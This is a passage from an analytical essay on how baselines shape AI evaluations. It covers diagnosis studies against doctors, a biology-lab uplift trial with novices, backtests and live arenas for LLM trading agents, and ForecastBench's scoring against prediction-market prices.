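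The small number of doctors is the weakest of the three objections, since even the best of them scored only 41%. The lack of references matters more, and a newer version of the study, published in *Science* in October 2026, indicates how much. WFMD's *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO scored 83%, compared with 36% for generalists who could consult reference materials. A Korean news report, *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026), gives a score of 22% for doctors without references. Textbooks and web searches reduced the system's lead from 61 points to 47. If the doctors in the two conditions were otherwise similar, nearly a quarter of the original lead came from withholding references. If any of the doctors found the published case online, references alone would account for less than that, but the system's lead is still large in either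 case.

The choice of cases affects the gap at least as much. In the Korean report, the system scored 80% and doctors 47% on a separate set of emergency department cases, a gap of 33 points. The journal's cases include no patients who were healthy or had a harmless complaint, so the 2025 study could not measure how often MAI-DxO would diagnose a disease that wasn't there. It is sensible for doctors to consider common illnesses first because those are more likely, but doing so may lower their scores on cases selected for being difficult.

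Neither version of the study compared the system with specialists or teams, who would normally handle such patients. The hospitals that treated these patients provide a rough upper limit for human performance. The journal publishes only cases with a known answer, so somebody eventually got practically all of them right, with far more time and help than one generalist has. The human score on these cases could therefore be anywhere from about 20% to nearly 100%, depending on which humans the researchers choose. Nori and colleagues ask whether AI should compete with individual doctors or with hospital teams. It would be reasonable to choose the baseline by intended use, since a lone generalist is a fair comparison for a remote clinic but not for a teaching hospital.

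Doctors are also a poor baseline for judging what Microsoft's panel of five adds. The obvious comparison is o3 alone, which was already right 78.6% of the time. With no cost limit, the panel raised accuracy by 3.3 points, which was not statistically significant, but it cut the cost of tests by 40%. Combining several panels produced a significant gain in accuracy. The panel helped weaker models more, and the average gain across models was 11 points. Still, almost all the gap between the doctors and MAI-DxO in the table comes from the underlying model.

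A simulation like this cannot show whether patients would benefit. Microsoft is planning a hospital study, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026).

### Doctors with and without a language model

A system that outperforms doctors won't necessarily improve their work, because they may ignore its advice when it is right or follow it when it is wrong. So in addition to comparing doctors with a model, clinical trials commonly compare doctors who have the model with doctors who don't, or the model alone with the model and a doctor together, according to *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026).

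An early trial of this kind gave its control group a strong set of tools. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 US doctors to work with or without GPT-4, a leading model at the time. Both groups could use their usual resources, such as Google or the medical reference UpToDate, but no other language models. The researchers could allow this because their six cases came from an unpublished collection. This avoids the problem that led Nori and colleagues to ban references, although unpublished cases are harder to obtain.

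The doctors had an hour to complete as many of the six cases as they could. Graders, who did not know which doctors had access to GPT-4, gave points for plausible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, the final answer and sensible next steps. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The estimated difference was 2 points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8), so the trial rules out a large benefit but not a modest one.

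GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%, an estimated 16 points above the control group, so the doctors who had GPT-4 evidently made little use of what it could do. This comparison is less certain than the main one, because it rests on three runs over six cases, with a prompt that the researchers had refined beforehand, and the interval for the gap runs from 2 to 30 points. The control group also spent a median of about nine and a half minutes on each case, and doctors in a hurry may leave out supporting evidence that a language model can write down in seconds. The scoring system rewards this evidence, so some of the model's lead could come from fuller answers rather than better diagnoses.

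Results were better in a trial about decisions on treatment and care. *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* gave 92 doctors five cases, and again both groups had their conventional resources. GPT-4 raised scores by 6.5 points (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 10.2), but the doctors who used it took about two minutes longer per case, according to the review *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*. Some of the gain might come from thinking for longer. A control group that had to spend the same extra time would help separate the effect of GPT-4 from the effect of more time.

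Other designs use weaker baselines. In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, 42 orthopaedic doctors diagnosed 40 cases on their own, then diagnosed them again the same day after seeing a model's suggestions. They could not consult outside references between the two rounds. An improvement in such a study shows the combined effect of the model and a second look on doctors working from memory, but not whether the model is more useful than a textbook.

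The effect may also be larger for people with less training. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a trial with 68 students, the share of correct diagnoses was 77.5% with a language model and 32.4% in the control group. This gain among students is weak evidence of how much the model would help a practising rheumatologist.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial with the most realistic control group. The trial included 9,691 patients at 16 clinics in Kenya. Clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and provide much of the country's primary care, saw the patients. The researchers randomly assigned 103 officers to use the clinics' record software with or without an assistant based on GPT-4o, which checked their notes and warned of possible mistakes.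 The officers without the assistant worked as usual, with their normal sources of information.

Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. Failure included unresolved symptoms that brought the patient back, emergency care and serious mistakes such as a missed diagnosis. The two groups were spread unevenly across clinics (one clinic contributed 329 patients to the AI group and only 24 to the control group), so the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and officers. After this adjustment, the odds of failure were instead 23% lower with AI, but the 95% interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The researchers had designed the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, so they could easily have missed a smaller benefit.

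Officers with the assistant did write better notes. Expert reviewers were more likely to find the diagnosis and treatment plan in them appropriate. But the software let officers copy the assistant's suggestions into the notes, so the improvement may partly reflect the quality of the model's text. Agweyu and colleagues also point out that these clinics already had regular audits and feedback, which left less room for improvement. That made them a demanding baseline, and the same assistant might achieve more in a clinic with fewer checks.

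### Beginners in a biology laboratory

Researchers who study the risks of AI also have to choose a baseline. Language models have outscored experts on written biology tests, which raises the concern that they could help beginners acquire laboratory skills that can be misused. But these tests compare models with experts and don't measure how much a model helps a beginner.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, studied 153 people with little or no laboratory experience who worked on five laboratory tasks without human guidance over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Everyone could use the internet, including search engines, online textbooks, YouTube and read-only access to discussion forums. About half, chosen at random, could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. For the control group,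 the researchers blocked all known language-model tools, including the AI summaries in search results.

The main outcome was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, but because so few people succeeded, its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters or more than doubling it.

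Some results suggest a modest benefit. The AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks and tended to get further through each task. In an analysis added afterwards, the researchers pooled the evidence from all five tasks and estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

The trial had little statistical power because the tasks were harder than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Experts and superforecasters in a separate survey predicted 12% and 27%, which was also much too high. With the control group's actual success rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It is much better evidence against a very large effect of mid-2025 models than against a moderate one, and it can't rule out larger effects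 from the stronger models released since.

Giving the control group the internet made the test harder for AI to pass, but also more informative. Suppose (with invented numbers) that 1% of beginners succeed with no information, 6% succeed with the internet, and 7% succeed with the internet and an AI model. The group with the AI model succeeds seven times as often as the group with no information, but only about 17% more often than the group with the internet alone. Without an internet control group, researchers would credit the AI model with help that people could already get from a video. This could have happened in the trial, where both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

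The right comparison depends on the decision it informs. To learn how much danger a new model would add, a company needs to compare the model with the tools people already have. Someone planning defences also needs the success rate itself, because an attacker is equally dangerous whether the help came from a chatbot or a video.

The tools people already have also change. By mid-2025, ordinary internet users had chatbots and AI summaries, so the control group had less help than a typical beginner outside the laboratory. The trial measured what language models as a whole add to the rest of the internet. A developer testing a new model today could instead use the previous model as the baseline, which would measure only what the new model adds to the previous one. If the first of five models raised the success rate by 20% over no AI, and each later model raised it by 20% over the one before,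 every release would look like a small improvement, but the fifth model's users would succeed about two and a half times as often as people without AI.

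## Trading tests on past and live markets

Trading tests can use the stock market's return as a baseline, which is cheaper than recruiting doctors or laboratory beginners. Evaluators measure that return with buy-and-hold, which means buying shares on the first day of the test and selling them on the last. Share prices tend to rise over long periods, so even a program that picks stocks at random will usually make money if it holds them for long enough. A profit alone, like Finley's 96.6%, is therefore weak evidence of skill.

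Most trading tests are backtests, which replay past data as if the system were deciding at the time. They are inexpensive to run, and anyone can repeat them. Their main weakness is look-ahead, the use of information that did not exist or was not public at the time of the simulated decision. Researchers can introduce it by accident, for example by testing only on companies they already know did well. Language models add more look-ahead because they are trained on text about the past. A model tested in 2026 on whether to sell shares in February 2020 may have been trained on accounts of the crash that followed.

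### Exposure and alpha

Buy-and-hold is a fair baseline only for a portfolio that carries about as much risk as the market does. A portfolio that keeps half its money in cash will lose about half as much as the market in a bad year, and so beat buy-and-hold without any skill. Economists correct for this with a regression. They fit the portfolio's daily returns on the returns of the market and of well-known styles of stock, such as fast-growing companies or recent winners:

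return above cash = alpha + *b* × market's return above cash + *g* × growth stocks' return above the market + noise

*b*, usually called beta, measures how much the portfolio tends to move when the market moves by 1%, and *g* measures how far it leans toward growth stocks. Exposure is the part of the return that comes from these two terms, and alpha is the rest.

In an invented example, a portfolio gains 12% in a year when cash pays 2%, the market gains 8% and growth stocks gain 13%. The regression gives a *b* of 1.0 and a *g* of 0.6.

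| Source of the return | Calculation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Cash | | 2% |
| Market exposure | 1.0 × (8% − 2%) | 6% |
| Growth exposure | 0.6 × (13% − 8%) | 3% |
| Return without any stock-picking | | 11% |
| Alpha | 12% − 11% | 1% |

The manager beat the market by four percentage points, but an investor could have earned three of them by putting some money into a low-fee fund of growth stocks. The remaining point may come from skill, luck, or an investment style that the regression left out.

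### FINSABER and the short tests before it

Li, Kim and colleagues looked at how researchers had tested nine trading systems built on language models (*Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?*, KDD data-mining conference, 2026). Seven had a stated test period and number of stocks. Four of those seven were tested on at most eight stocks over at most eight months, including TradingAgents, which was tested on three stocks over three months. The tests often used famous stocks such as Tesla and Amazon, which are famous partly because their prices rose so much.

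The researchers built a backtesting framework called FINSABER and started by repeating one of these tests. FinMem is a trading agent, a program that repeatedly sends a language model prices and news and turns its replies into trades. Its published results included a 61.8% gain on Tesla between October 2022 and April 2023. The table also gives the Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above cash divided by how much returns fluctuate. FinAgent is another trading agent, and ARIMA is a decades-old statistical method that forecasts a series from its past values.

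| Method, trading Tesla | Return | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|
| FinMem, as published | 61.8% | 2.68 |
| FinMem, re-run with GPT-4o-mini | 19.9% | 0.93 |
| FinMem, re-run with GPT-4o | 5.3% | 0.40 |
| FinAgent, re-run with GPT-4o-mini | 29.1% | 1.39 |
| ARIMA | 15.0% | 0.60 |
| Buy-and-hold | −20.5% | −0.34 |

The re-runs gave much lower figures than the original, but they still beat buy-and-hold easily, which counts in the agents' favour. They were not exact copies because the earlier studies left out details such as trading costs, but fees are unlikely to explain a gap of over 40 points. Changing only the model moved FinMem's return by nearly 15 points, so the model and the randomness in its replies probably matter more.

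FinMem's results over the same six months were weaker on other stocks. With GPT-4o, it had a lower Sharpe ratio than buy-and-hold on Netflix, Amazon and Microsoft. With GPT-4o-mini, it did better than buy-and-hold on Netflix and Amazon but lost money on Microsoft, where buy-and-hold gained 21%.

Li, Kim and colleagues then extended the test to 2004–2024, or to as much of that period as each stock had been listed. On Tesla, both agents had higher annual returns than buy-and-hold (42% for FinMem and 60% for FinAgent, against 38%), but their Sharpe ratios were about the same or lower. On the other three stocks, buy-and-hold had a higher Sharpe ratio than both agents.

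Four stocks that are well known today are still a biased sample, so the researchers also drew stocks from the S&P 500 as it stood at the start of each test window, including companies that later left the stock exchange. Their four selection methods covered more than 100 stocks in total. Under the method that picked five stocks at random, the average Sharpe ratio was 0.32 for buy-and-hold, 0.09 for FinAgent and −0.25 for FinMem, and the differences from buy-and-hold were statistically significant.

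FinAgent's best result came on stocks that had recently risen. It earned 14.0% a year on these, compared with 9.9% for buy-and-hold, but its average Sharpe ratio was lower (0.10 against 0.38). Its alpha in the regression was 6.6% a year, which was not significant (*p* = 0.35). The regression adjusted only for market exposure, so some of that alpha may come from the known tendency of recent winners to keep rising. The other alphas were all negative and not significant.

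The models' training data probably covered many of the years the agents were trading, which gave the agents an advantage. They were also handicapped by having to trade one stock at a time. The results are averages over those stocks, so the test does not measure how well an agent would balance a whole portfolio. The agents and their models were also well behind the best available by the time the paper appeared.

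### Ninety-one runs in three markets

*LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) tested six newer models on a benchmark called rta-bench-1. The models traded 56 large American stocks in three periods: a rising market (January to November 2026), a falling one (2022), and a crash followed by a rebound (2020). After every fifth trading day, each model received prices, indicators and up to three recent headlines per stock, and could place orders. It could hold at most ten stocks, could not borrow or bet on falling prices, and paid realistic trading costs. The models ranged from Llama 3.2 3B, small enough to run on a laptop, to mid-size commercial ones such as Claude Sonnet 4.6, so the study doesn't show what the largest models of late 2026 can do.

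The agent saw real company names and dates in half of the setups and traded "blind", with both hidden, in the other half. These are the average returns of the blind runs, along with three simple baselines. SPY is a fund that tracks the S&P 500, and the trend-following rule holds stocks whose recent average price is above their longer-run average.

| | 2026 rally | 2022 fall | 2020 crash and rebound |
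|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 7.8% | −3.7% | 0.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 6.3% | −8.4% | 13.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.2% | −5.3% | 16.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.1% | 0.4% | 25.4% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2.4% | 1.4% | 7.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.6% | −1.6% | 10.6% |
| SPY, buy-and-hold | 12.1% | −18.6% | 17.2% |
| All 56 stocks equally, buy-and-hold | 11.4% | −12.4% | 40.1% |
| Trend-following rule | 19.0% | −5.9% | 67.4% |

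The 2022 results alone would make every model look better than the market, five of them by more than 13 points. This is mostly because the agents kept more than half of their money in cash that year. They also kept more than half in cash in 2020, but at the wrong times. Their average share in stocks fell from 69% at the market's peak in February to 14% at its low in March, and had risen only to 42% by the end of June, when prices had already regained most of their losses.

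The table also contains an example of look-ahead. Holding all 56 stocks in 2020 earned more than twice as much as holding SPY, because Wang chose companies that are among the largest today, and many of them became large because their shares rose in 2020. The agents and the trend-following rule had the same advantage, so 67.4% is not a realistic estimate of what the rule would have earned at the time.

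Wang ran a regression on each of the 91 runs, with exposures to the market, small companies, growth stocks and recent winners. No run had a significant alpha. In the median run, exposure made up 78% of the return, counting gains and losses by their size so they don't cancel out. The invented portfolio above would score 90%, because exposure supplied nine of its ten points above cash.

A single run of about a year is too short to show much. The standard error of a typical run's alpha was 7.2 points a year, so an agent would have needed an alpha of about 14% to reach significance. The average over all runs is a better test. It was −2.3% a year, with a 95% interval from −4.7% to 0.1%, which makes it unlikely that these agents were good stock-pickers on average. It does less to rule out a single good model. Sonnet 4.6 had small positive alphas in two of the three periods, but one blind run in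 each is too few to tell whether they reflect skill or chance.

Luck also makes it hard to rank the models. When Wang repeated a run with the same model and period but a different random seed, the return changed by an average of 5.2 points. The gap between the best and worst models of 2026 was only 8.7 points.

On a smaller set of stocks and funds, telling GPT-5.6 Luna to keep at least 30% of its money in cash raised its return by 11.9 points in 2022 and lowered it by 21.4 points in 2020. Its choice of stocks did not improve in either year. A builder who tested the prompt only on 2022 could have mistaken the gain from holding less in the market for skill.

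Wang reports a similar result from another benchmark, KTD-Fin, in which agents trading Chinese stocks earned most of their returns from market and style exposure. Wang also cites position papers arguing that an agent's reported alpha should not count as a reason to deploy it until researchers have ruled out look-ahead and similar biases.

### Random stocks as a baseline

Alpha gives one number per run, but each run contains up to several hundred decisions. To score the decisions, Wang used a conditional random baseline, which replaces the stock in each decision with a random one from the same sector and keeps the day and direction of the trade. He repeated this 1,000 times and ranked the agent's actual result among the random ones. An agent without skill should land at the 50th percentile on average.

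A random pick from the same sector on the same day is a chance baseline, but it is much harder to beat than a coin flip. If an agent buys shares in a chipmaker and the price rises by 4% in a week when chipmakers as a group rose by 5%, a random choice among them would usually have done better. Fixing the day and the sector removes the effect of a rising market or a popular industry, so the comparison measures only the agent's choice of company.

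The agents' average percentile was 54. Seven runs landed above the 95th percentile and six below the 5th, compared with the four or five expected at each end by luck alone. When Wang replaced the holdings of whole portfolios in the same way, the average percentile was 48 using stocks from the same sector and 55 using stocks from any sector. The agents may have gained a little from choosing sectors, but not from choosing companies within them.

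A plain comparison with SPY would have been misleading. Twenty trading days after a purchase, the stocks the agents bought had beaten SPY by an average of 1.01%, a statistically significant difference. But the stocks they sold had also beaten it, by 0.94%. Both groups did well because the list consists of companies that went on to be large.

### News that arrives too early

Many backtests match headlines to prices by calendar date. American stock exchanges close at 4 p.m. in New York, and companies often publish their results a few minutes later. Suppose a company's shares close at $100, the company announces excellent profits at 4:05, and the shares open at $104 the next morning. Such a backtest lets the system buy at $100 in response to the headline, although nobody who waited for the news could have bought at the close.

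Wang measured the effect by testing a simple rule on the 2026 data. The rule was to buy a company's stock for one day after a headline said that the company had beaten expectations or raised its outlook, and to bet against the stock after a headline said the opposite.

| How the backtest handles news | Average result per trade | Trades |
|---|---|---|
| By calendar date, trading from close to close | +32.0 basis points | 444 |
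| By minute of publication, trading from the next opening | −6.7 basis points | 458 |

The gap comes from 178 headlines published after the market closed. Trading on them appears to earn 103.0 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) per trade when the backtest uses only their dates, but loses 8.3 when it uses the correct times.

The language-model agents did not earn higher returns when they saw the evening's headlines before deciding. Their orders still went through at the next morning's price, which already reflected the news. So a backtest distorts results most when it both reveals news early and lets the system trade at the old price.

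Wang also tested whether the agents gained anything from news. All the models that regularly traded preferred stocks with good news. Yet removing the headlines changed the returns of two of the models by an average of only −0.3 points (95% interval −3.4 to 2.7), and replacing them with headlines about the wrong company changed returns by −2.2 points (−5.3 to 1.1). The intervals are wide enough that news could have helped modestly. But the news score in the prompt had almost no correlation with a stock's performance over the following week, as one would expect if the good news was already priced in.

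In *Assessing the Benefits of Optimized Agentic AI Systems for Asset Pricing*, a set of conference slides, Koijen and Levy (2026) had language models read what companies told investors about their quarterly results and predict how the share price would react. GEPA, an automatic method that rewrites a prompt based on its past mistakes, produced a prompt that told the model to assume that "good" is "priced in" and to treat record profits with 20% growth as neutral news. This reduced the squared error in training by about 30%, mostly by removing the model's excessive optimism and much less by helping it tell good announcements from bad ones.

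The slides also contain some of the better evidence against the sceptics. Koijen and Levy ran the models in real time, so the models could not benefit from look-ahead. The models' predictions, combined with the standard measure of how far profits differed from forecasts, explained 11 to 16% of the variation in price reactions. A second optimisation method raised this to as much as 19% for one model. Language models therefore extract financially relevant information from text. But explaining a price reaction doesn't mean a model could profit from it, because other traders may have moved the price by the time the model reads the announcement.

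Researchers can miss leaks even when they test for them. Wang's software automatically tests for look-ahead by replacing all data after a chosen day with random data and checking that nothing the agent saw before that day changes. He planted 48 leaks to check the test. With the software's default choice of days, it missed three of the four kinds of leak in every 2026 run he checked, because the agent didn't trade on any of those days. The test caught all 48 leaks when he moved it to days when the agent did trade.

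### What the models remember

Correct timestamps don't help if the model learned the outcomes in training. To test for this, Wang asked models how individual stocks had moved over 20-day periods in 2022, without giving them any data. GPT-5.6 Luna named the right direction 75% of the time, compared with 53% for always giving the more common answer. Its estimates had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the real moves. For periods after its training data ended, the correlation fell to 0.25, with an interval that includes zero. Sonnet 4.6 also recalled the 2022 moves fairly well, with a correlation of 0.52, but Llama 3.2 3B did not (0.06).

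This memory did not improve trading. When GPT-5.6 Luna forecast price moves from data, adding the real company names did not make its forecasts more accurate. Across 43 pairs of runs, agents that saw names and dates earned 1.3 points more than agents that did not, but they also had more market exposure in 38 of the pairs, and they did not produce more significant alphas. Wang warns that the result may not carry over to other tasks. A model might use its memory if prompted to, for example by being asked what it knows about the month in question.

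The agents in this benchmark also had no information that other traders lacked. They read public prices and headlines about some of the most closely watched companies in the world, usually hours after publication. Grossman and Stiglitz argued that prices leave a reward mainly for costly information, so a large alpha would have been more surprising. An agent could do better with private data, or by trading in small companies, whose prices absorb news more slowly.

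### What a few months can establish

Trading only after a model's training data ends avoids the memory problem but makes the test short. The standard error of an alpha shrinks with the square root of the test's length, so we can scale Wang's figure of 7.2 points for one year to estimate roughly what tests of other lengths can detect.

| Length of test | Smallest yearly alpha that would be significant |
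|---|---|
| Two weeks | 71% |
| 50 trading days | 32% |
| 82 trading days | 25% |
| One year | 14% |
| Five years | 6% |
| Twenty years | 3% |

An alpha of 3% a year would be an excellent result for a professional fund, but a test would need about twenty years to detect it. The test would need to be even longer for portfolios that hold fewer stocks or use borrowed money, because their returns fluctuate more. A test of a few months can detect very bad or very good performance, but not an ordinary edge.

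The 82-day row corresponds to *STOCKBENCH* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2025), which had 13 models trade 20 large American stocks from March to June 2025. According to the abstract, most models struggle to beat buy-and-hold, but in the results table eight of the 13 returned 1.1% to 2.5%, compared with 0.4% for buy-and-hold. All 13 also had a smaller maximum loss from peak to trough than buy-and-hold. But the agents started with only cash, while the baseline was fully invested from the first day, and the test ignores trading costs. The leads are also small compared with chance variation. The returns of Kimi-K2, the top-ranked model, had a standard deviation of 1.7 percentage points over three runs.

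Chen and colleagues then tried two other periods. All the agents did worse than buy-and-hold from January to April 2025, when prices fell, and better from May to August, when they rose. Cash-heavy portfolios would do the opposite, so the agents may have favoured riskier stocks, but it's hard to know without a regression. One model went from last place in the first period to first place in the second.

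The number of independent bets and the number of months both matter. Ten large stocks mostly rise and fall together, so a year of trading them is a fairly small sample. A trader who makes small bets on hundreds of unrelated questions collects evidence much faster, which is one reason prediction market results can be more convincing than stock trading results from a similar period.

### Live arenas

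In a live test, the system trades at current prices, so look-ahead is impossible. But each day happens only once, so a model released later can't trade live on the same days. *AlphaForgeBench* (2026) points out that nobody can repeat a live result, and that language models may trade very differently from one run to the next, even with settings that should make their output predictable.

*LiveTradeBench* (Yu, Li and You, 2025) followed 21 models for 50 trading days from August to October 2025. The prices were real, but the portfolios were simulated, with no trading costs. All 21 models gained between 1.8% and 6.3% on stocks. The results table has no row for buy-and-hold or an index, so a reader can't tell whether any model beat the market. By the estimate above, even an alpha as large as the best model's whole gain would barely have been statistically significant.

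The same models also traded on Polymarket, and 17 of the 21 lost money. The median loss was 22%. Prediction markets don't tend to rise over time as shares do, because one trader's gain is another's loss. The contrast suggests that a rising stock market accounted for much of the models' returns on shares. The models that did well in one market were no more likely than the rest to do well in the other.

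Yu and colleagues argue that the agents were not just guessing, because their results would have been worse if each decision had taken effect several days late. A delayed copy of the agent's own portfolio is a good baseline because it keeps the agent's general preferences and removes only its timing. On Polymarket, the delay cost about 2%. On stocks, the effect was small, and a two-day delay helped very slightly. So the agents reacted to current information on Polymarket, although most lost money there.

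*When Agents Trade* (Qian, Peng and colleagues, 2025) reaches the more optimistic conclusion that its agents consistently outperform buy-and-hold, but its results table does not support this. In a live test called Agent Market Arena, run in August and September 2025, four types of agent, each using five models in turn, traded two stocks (Tesla and the drug company BioMarin) and two cryptocurrencies (Bitcoin and Ether).

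| Asset | Buy-and-hold return | Combinations of agent and model that did better |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla | 46.9% | 0 of 20 |
| BioMarin | −6.9% | 16 of 20 |
| Bitcoin | 0.7% | 2 of 20 |
| Ether | 18.6% | 5 of 20 |

Most of the successes were on the only asset that fell, where holding less was an advantage. The five successes on Ether all came from one type of agent, which had exactly the same result with every model, so they count as closer to one success than five. The strongest evidence for the agents comes from Tesla, where one combination earned 40.8% with smaller swings than the stock. Its Sharpe ratio was 6.47, compared with 6.00 for buy-and-hold, but two months is far too short to tell whether the difference is due to chance.

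Alpha Arena, the best-known arena, had the worst results. Nof1, a start-up, gave eight leading models $10,000 each in four two-week contests. According to a 2026 Bloomberg article reprinted by ThinkAdvisor, the models lost about a third of the money overall, and only six of the 32 results were profitable. One contest encouraged heavy borrowing, and some models traded far too often. In the contest that produced the best result, the winner, Grok 4.20, made 158 trades, while a Qwen model made 1,418. Frequent trading can lose money even when the forecasts behind it are slightly better than the market's, so these losses are better evidence about the models' trading discipline than about their knowledge.

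The article also cites the blog Flat Circle, which followed 11 such arenas. Each had at least one profitable model, but the median model made money in only two. When many models compete, at least one will usually profit by luck, so the median is more useful.

Alongside these results, ThinkAdvisor reports a success from Intelligent Alpha, a firm whose fund relies on language models. The firm tests how well models predict company earnings, and in late 2025 ChatGPT correctly predicted the direction of earnings estimates 68% of the time. The article does not include the base rate, meaning how often estimates moved in each direction. If they moved in the same direction in 65% of cases, always predicting that direction would have scored nearly as well.

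The people who comment on these contests often have something to sell. Nof1's founder says that language models can't make money without elaborate supporting software, and his company's business is a system for building trading agents. Flat Circle's author thinks that the arenas are too short and noisy for firm conclusions. He also thinks that the same agents would do better inside a hedge fund with proprietary research and faster trading, but no public test has compared agents in the two settings.

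### Profits claimed by start-ups

The largest reported profits come from companies that have published the least evidence. Astral Codex Ten's 2026 post *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* repeats what two founders told the blogger. One, from the start-up Preseen, said his AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a large American prediction market. The other, from FutureSearch, said his company was beating the stock market by 25% with a market-neutral portfolio and had beaten Kalshi and Polymarket by similar margins. The blogger believes them, but the post includes no account statements or audit, and both founders benefit if people believe the claims.

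Luck is an unlikely explanation for the Kalshi profit, if the figures are right. In a fair game, no betting strategy has more than a 1 in *K* chance of multiplying the starting money by *K*. Turning $35 into $2 million multiplies it by about 57,000 (the post rounds this up to 100,000), so at most about one account in 57,000 would manage it by chance, and fewer after fees. Kalshi has many customers, so one of them could still have got there by luck, and that person would be much more likely to tell the story than one who lost $35. But the post describes AI systems as betting on hundreds of markets a week, and spreading small bets that widely makes such a lucky streak far less likely than staking everything on a few long shots. The calculation assumes that the founder added no money along the way and isn't leaving out other accounts that failed.

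If verified, the record would be the strongest result here against the view that AI systems only match the market. But the founder said he could not repeat it, because his AI had already taken most of the easy profits and rivals with similar systems had entered the market. That is plausible in a market with many small, neglected contracts. Even a verified record would be weak evidence about trading shares in Apple or Tesla, where a pricing mistake attracts far more money.

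FutureSearch's claim is harder to assess. A market-neutral portfolio bets on some stocks and against others to keep its market exposure close to zero. Its natural baseline is cash, and beating the stock market by 25% would imply a very large alpha. But the post does not give the length of the record or the volatility of the returns. If the returns had an annual standard deviation of 15%, a 25-point lead over one year would be less than two standard errors from zero. The portfolio could also be exposed to a style, such as favoring recent winners.

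Astral Codex Ten reports that Preseen's bot beat every human in Market Pulse, a tournament of financial questions run by the forecasting site Metaculus. This is the company's one relevant result that doesn't depend on its founder's word. Metaculus scores the entries, so the company cannot choose which forecasts to show. The tournament measures the quality of forecasts, but not whether anyone could have traded on them at a profit.

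Public evidence on AI trading is likely to be skewed in both directions. Start-ups that want customers announce their best results, while traders with a working method have good reason to keep quiet. Alexander Izydorczyk, a former head of data science at the hedge fund Coatue, wrote on his blog that no AI trading bot he follows has shown a lasting edge. In a passage quoted by ThinkAdvisor, he added that "you will not hear about it for a while" when such strategies do start to work.

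## AI forecasts scored against prediction-market prices

An evaluator can compare an AI system with a market by recording the system's forecast and the market price for the same question, then scoring both when the outcome is known. This requires no trades, so fees and bet sizes don't matter, and a test can cover thousands of questions. But a system that sees the market price can score well just by repeating it.

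### How ForecastBench works

Much of the evidence comes from ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs. Every two weeks it releases new questions about events that have not happened yet, so no model can have learned the answers in training. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes two types of question. Dataset questions are templates filled in with public statistics, for example whether a country will have more protests next month than this month. Market questions come from prediction markets such as Polymarket and Manifold, and from sites such as Metaculus, which have no trading and where the "price" is the users' combined forecast. Each round now has 250 questions of each type.

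The organisers assemble the questions ten days before the forecasts are due and save the price of every market question at that point. Some models get this price, called the shown price, in their prompts. In the first results, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a Brier score of 0.107 on market questions with the shown price and 0.133 with the same instructions but no price. Its score on dataset questions was 0.138 with or without the price. *AIA Forecaster* later calculated that the shown price alone would have scored 0.096 on those market questions, so the model would have done better by copying it exactly.

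In October 2025, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that some models had learned to come close to copying the market prices they were shown. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was the best model on market questions at the time, ahead of several newer ones. Its forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the shown prices. It gave exactly the shown price on 26 of 122 questions, and its median difference from the price was half a percentage point. Bastani and colleagues note that this was not ideal even as a shortcut, because the price was ten days old and a newer one would have been more accurate.

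ForecastBench therefore has two leaderboards. On the Baseline board, models get no market price and no tools. On the Tournament board, they get the price and can use any method, including web search and combining models. The results below are from the Tournament board unless stated otherwise.

The scoring has also changed since the 2024 version, which scored unsettled market questions against the platform's latest price and so rewarded agreement with the market. For each settled question, the Tournament board now subtracts the squared error of the market price on the due date from the forecaster's squared error. Averaging these differences and reversing the sign gives the forecaster's edge over the market.

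### The score for copying the price

The pseudonymous analyst Dominus worked out what this scoring implies for a forecaster who adds nothing. ForecastBench converts the average difference into an index:

index = 100 × (1 − √(average difference + *C*))

Here *C* is the average squared error of the due-date price over all settled market questions, which was 0.0769 on 11 August 2026. On the index, a perfect forecaster would score 100 and one who always said 50% would score 50. Copying the due-date price would give an average difference of zero and an index of 72.26, but no forecasters received that price. The price they were shown is less accurate because it is older, and copying it would score 70.93.

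| Forecaster | Index | Equivalent Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 50 | 0.250 |
| ForecastBench's own baseline models, without the price | 51.5 | 0.235 |
| The same models with the shown price | 68.1 | 0.102 |
| Copying the shown price | 70.93 | 0.085 |
| Copying the due-date price | 72.26 | 0.077 |
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 75.6 | 0.060 |
| Cassi, an AI system | 76.6 | 0.055 |

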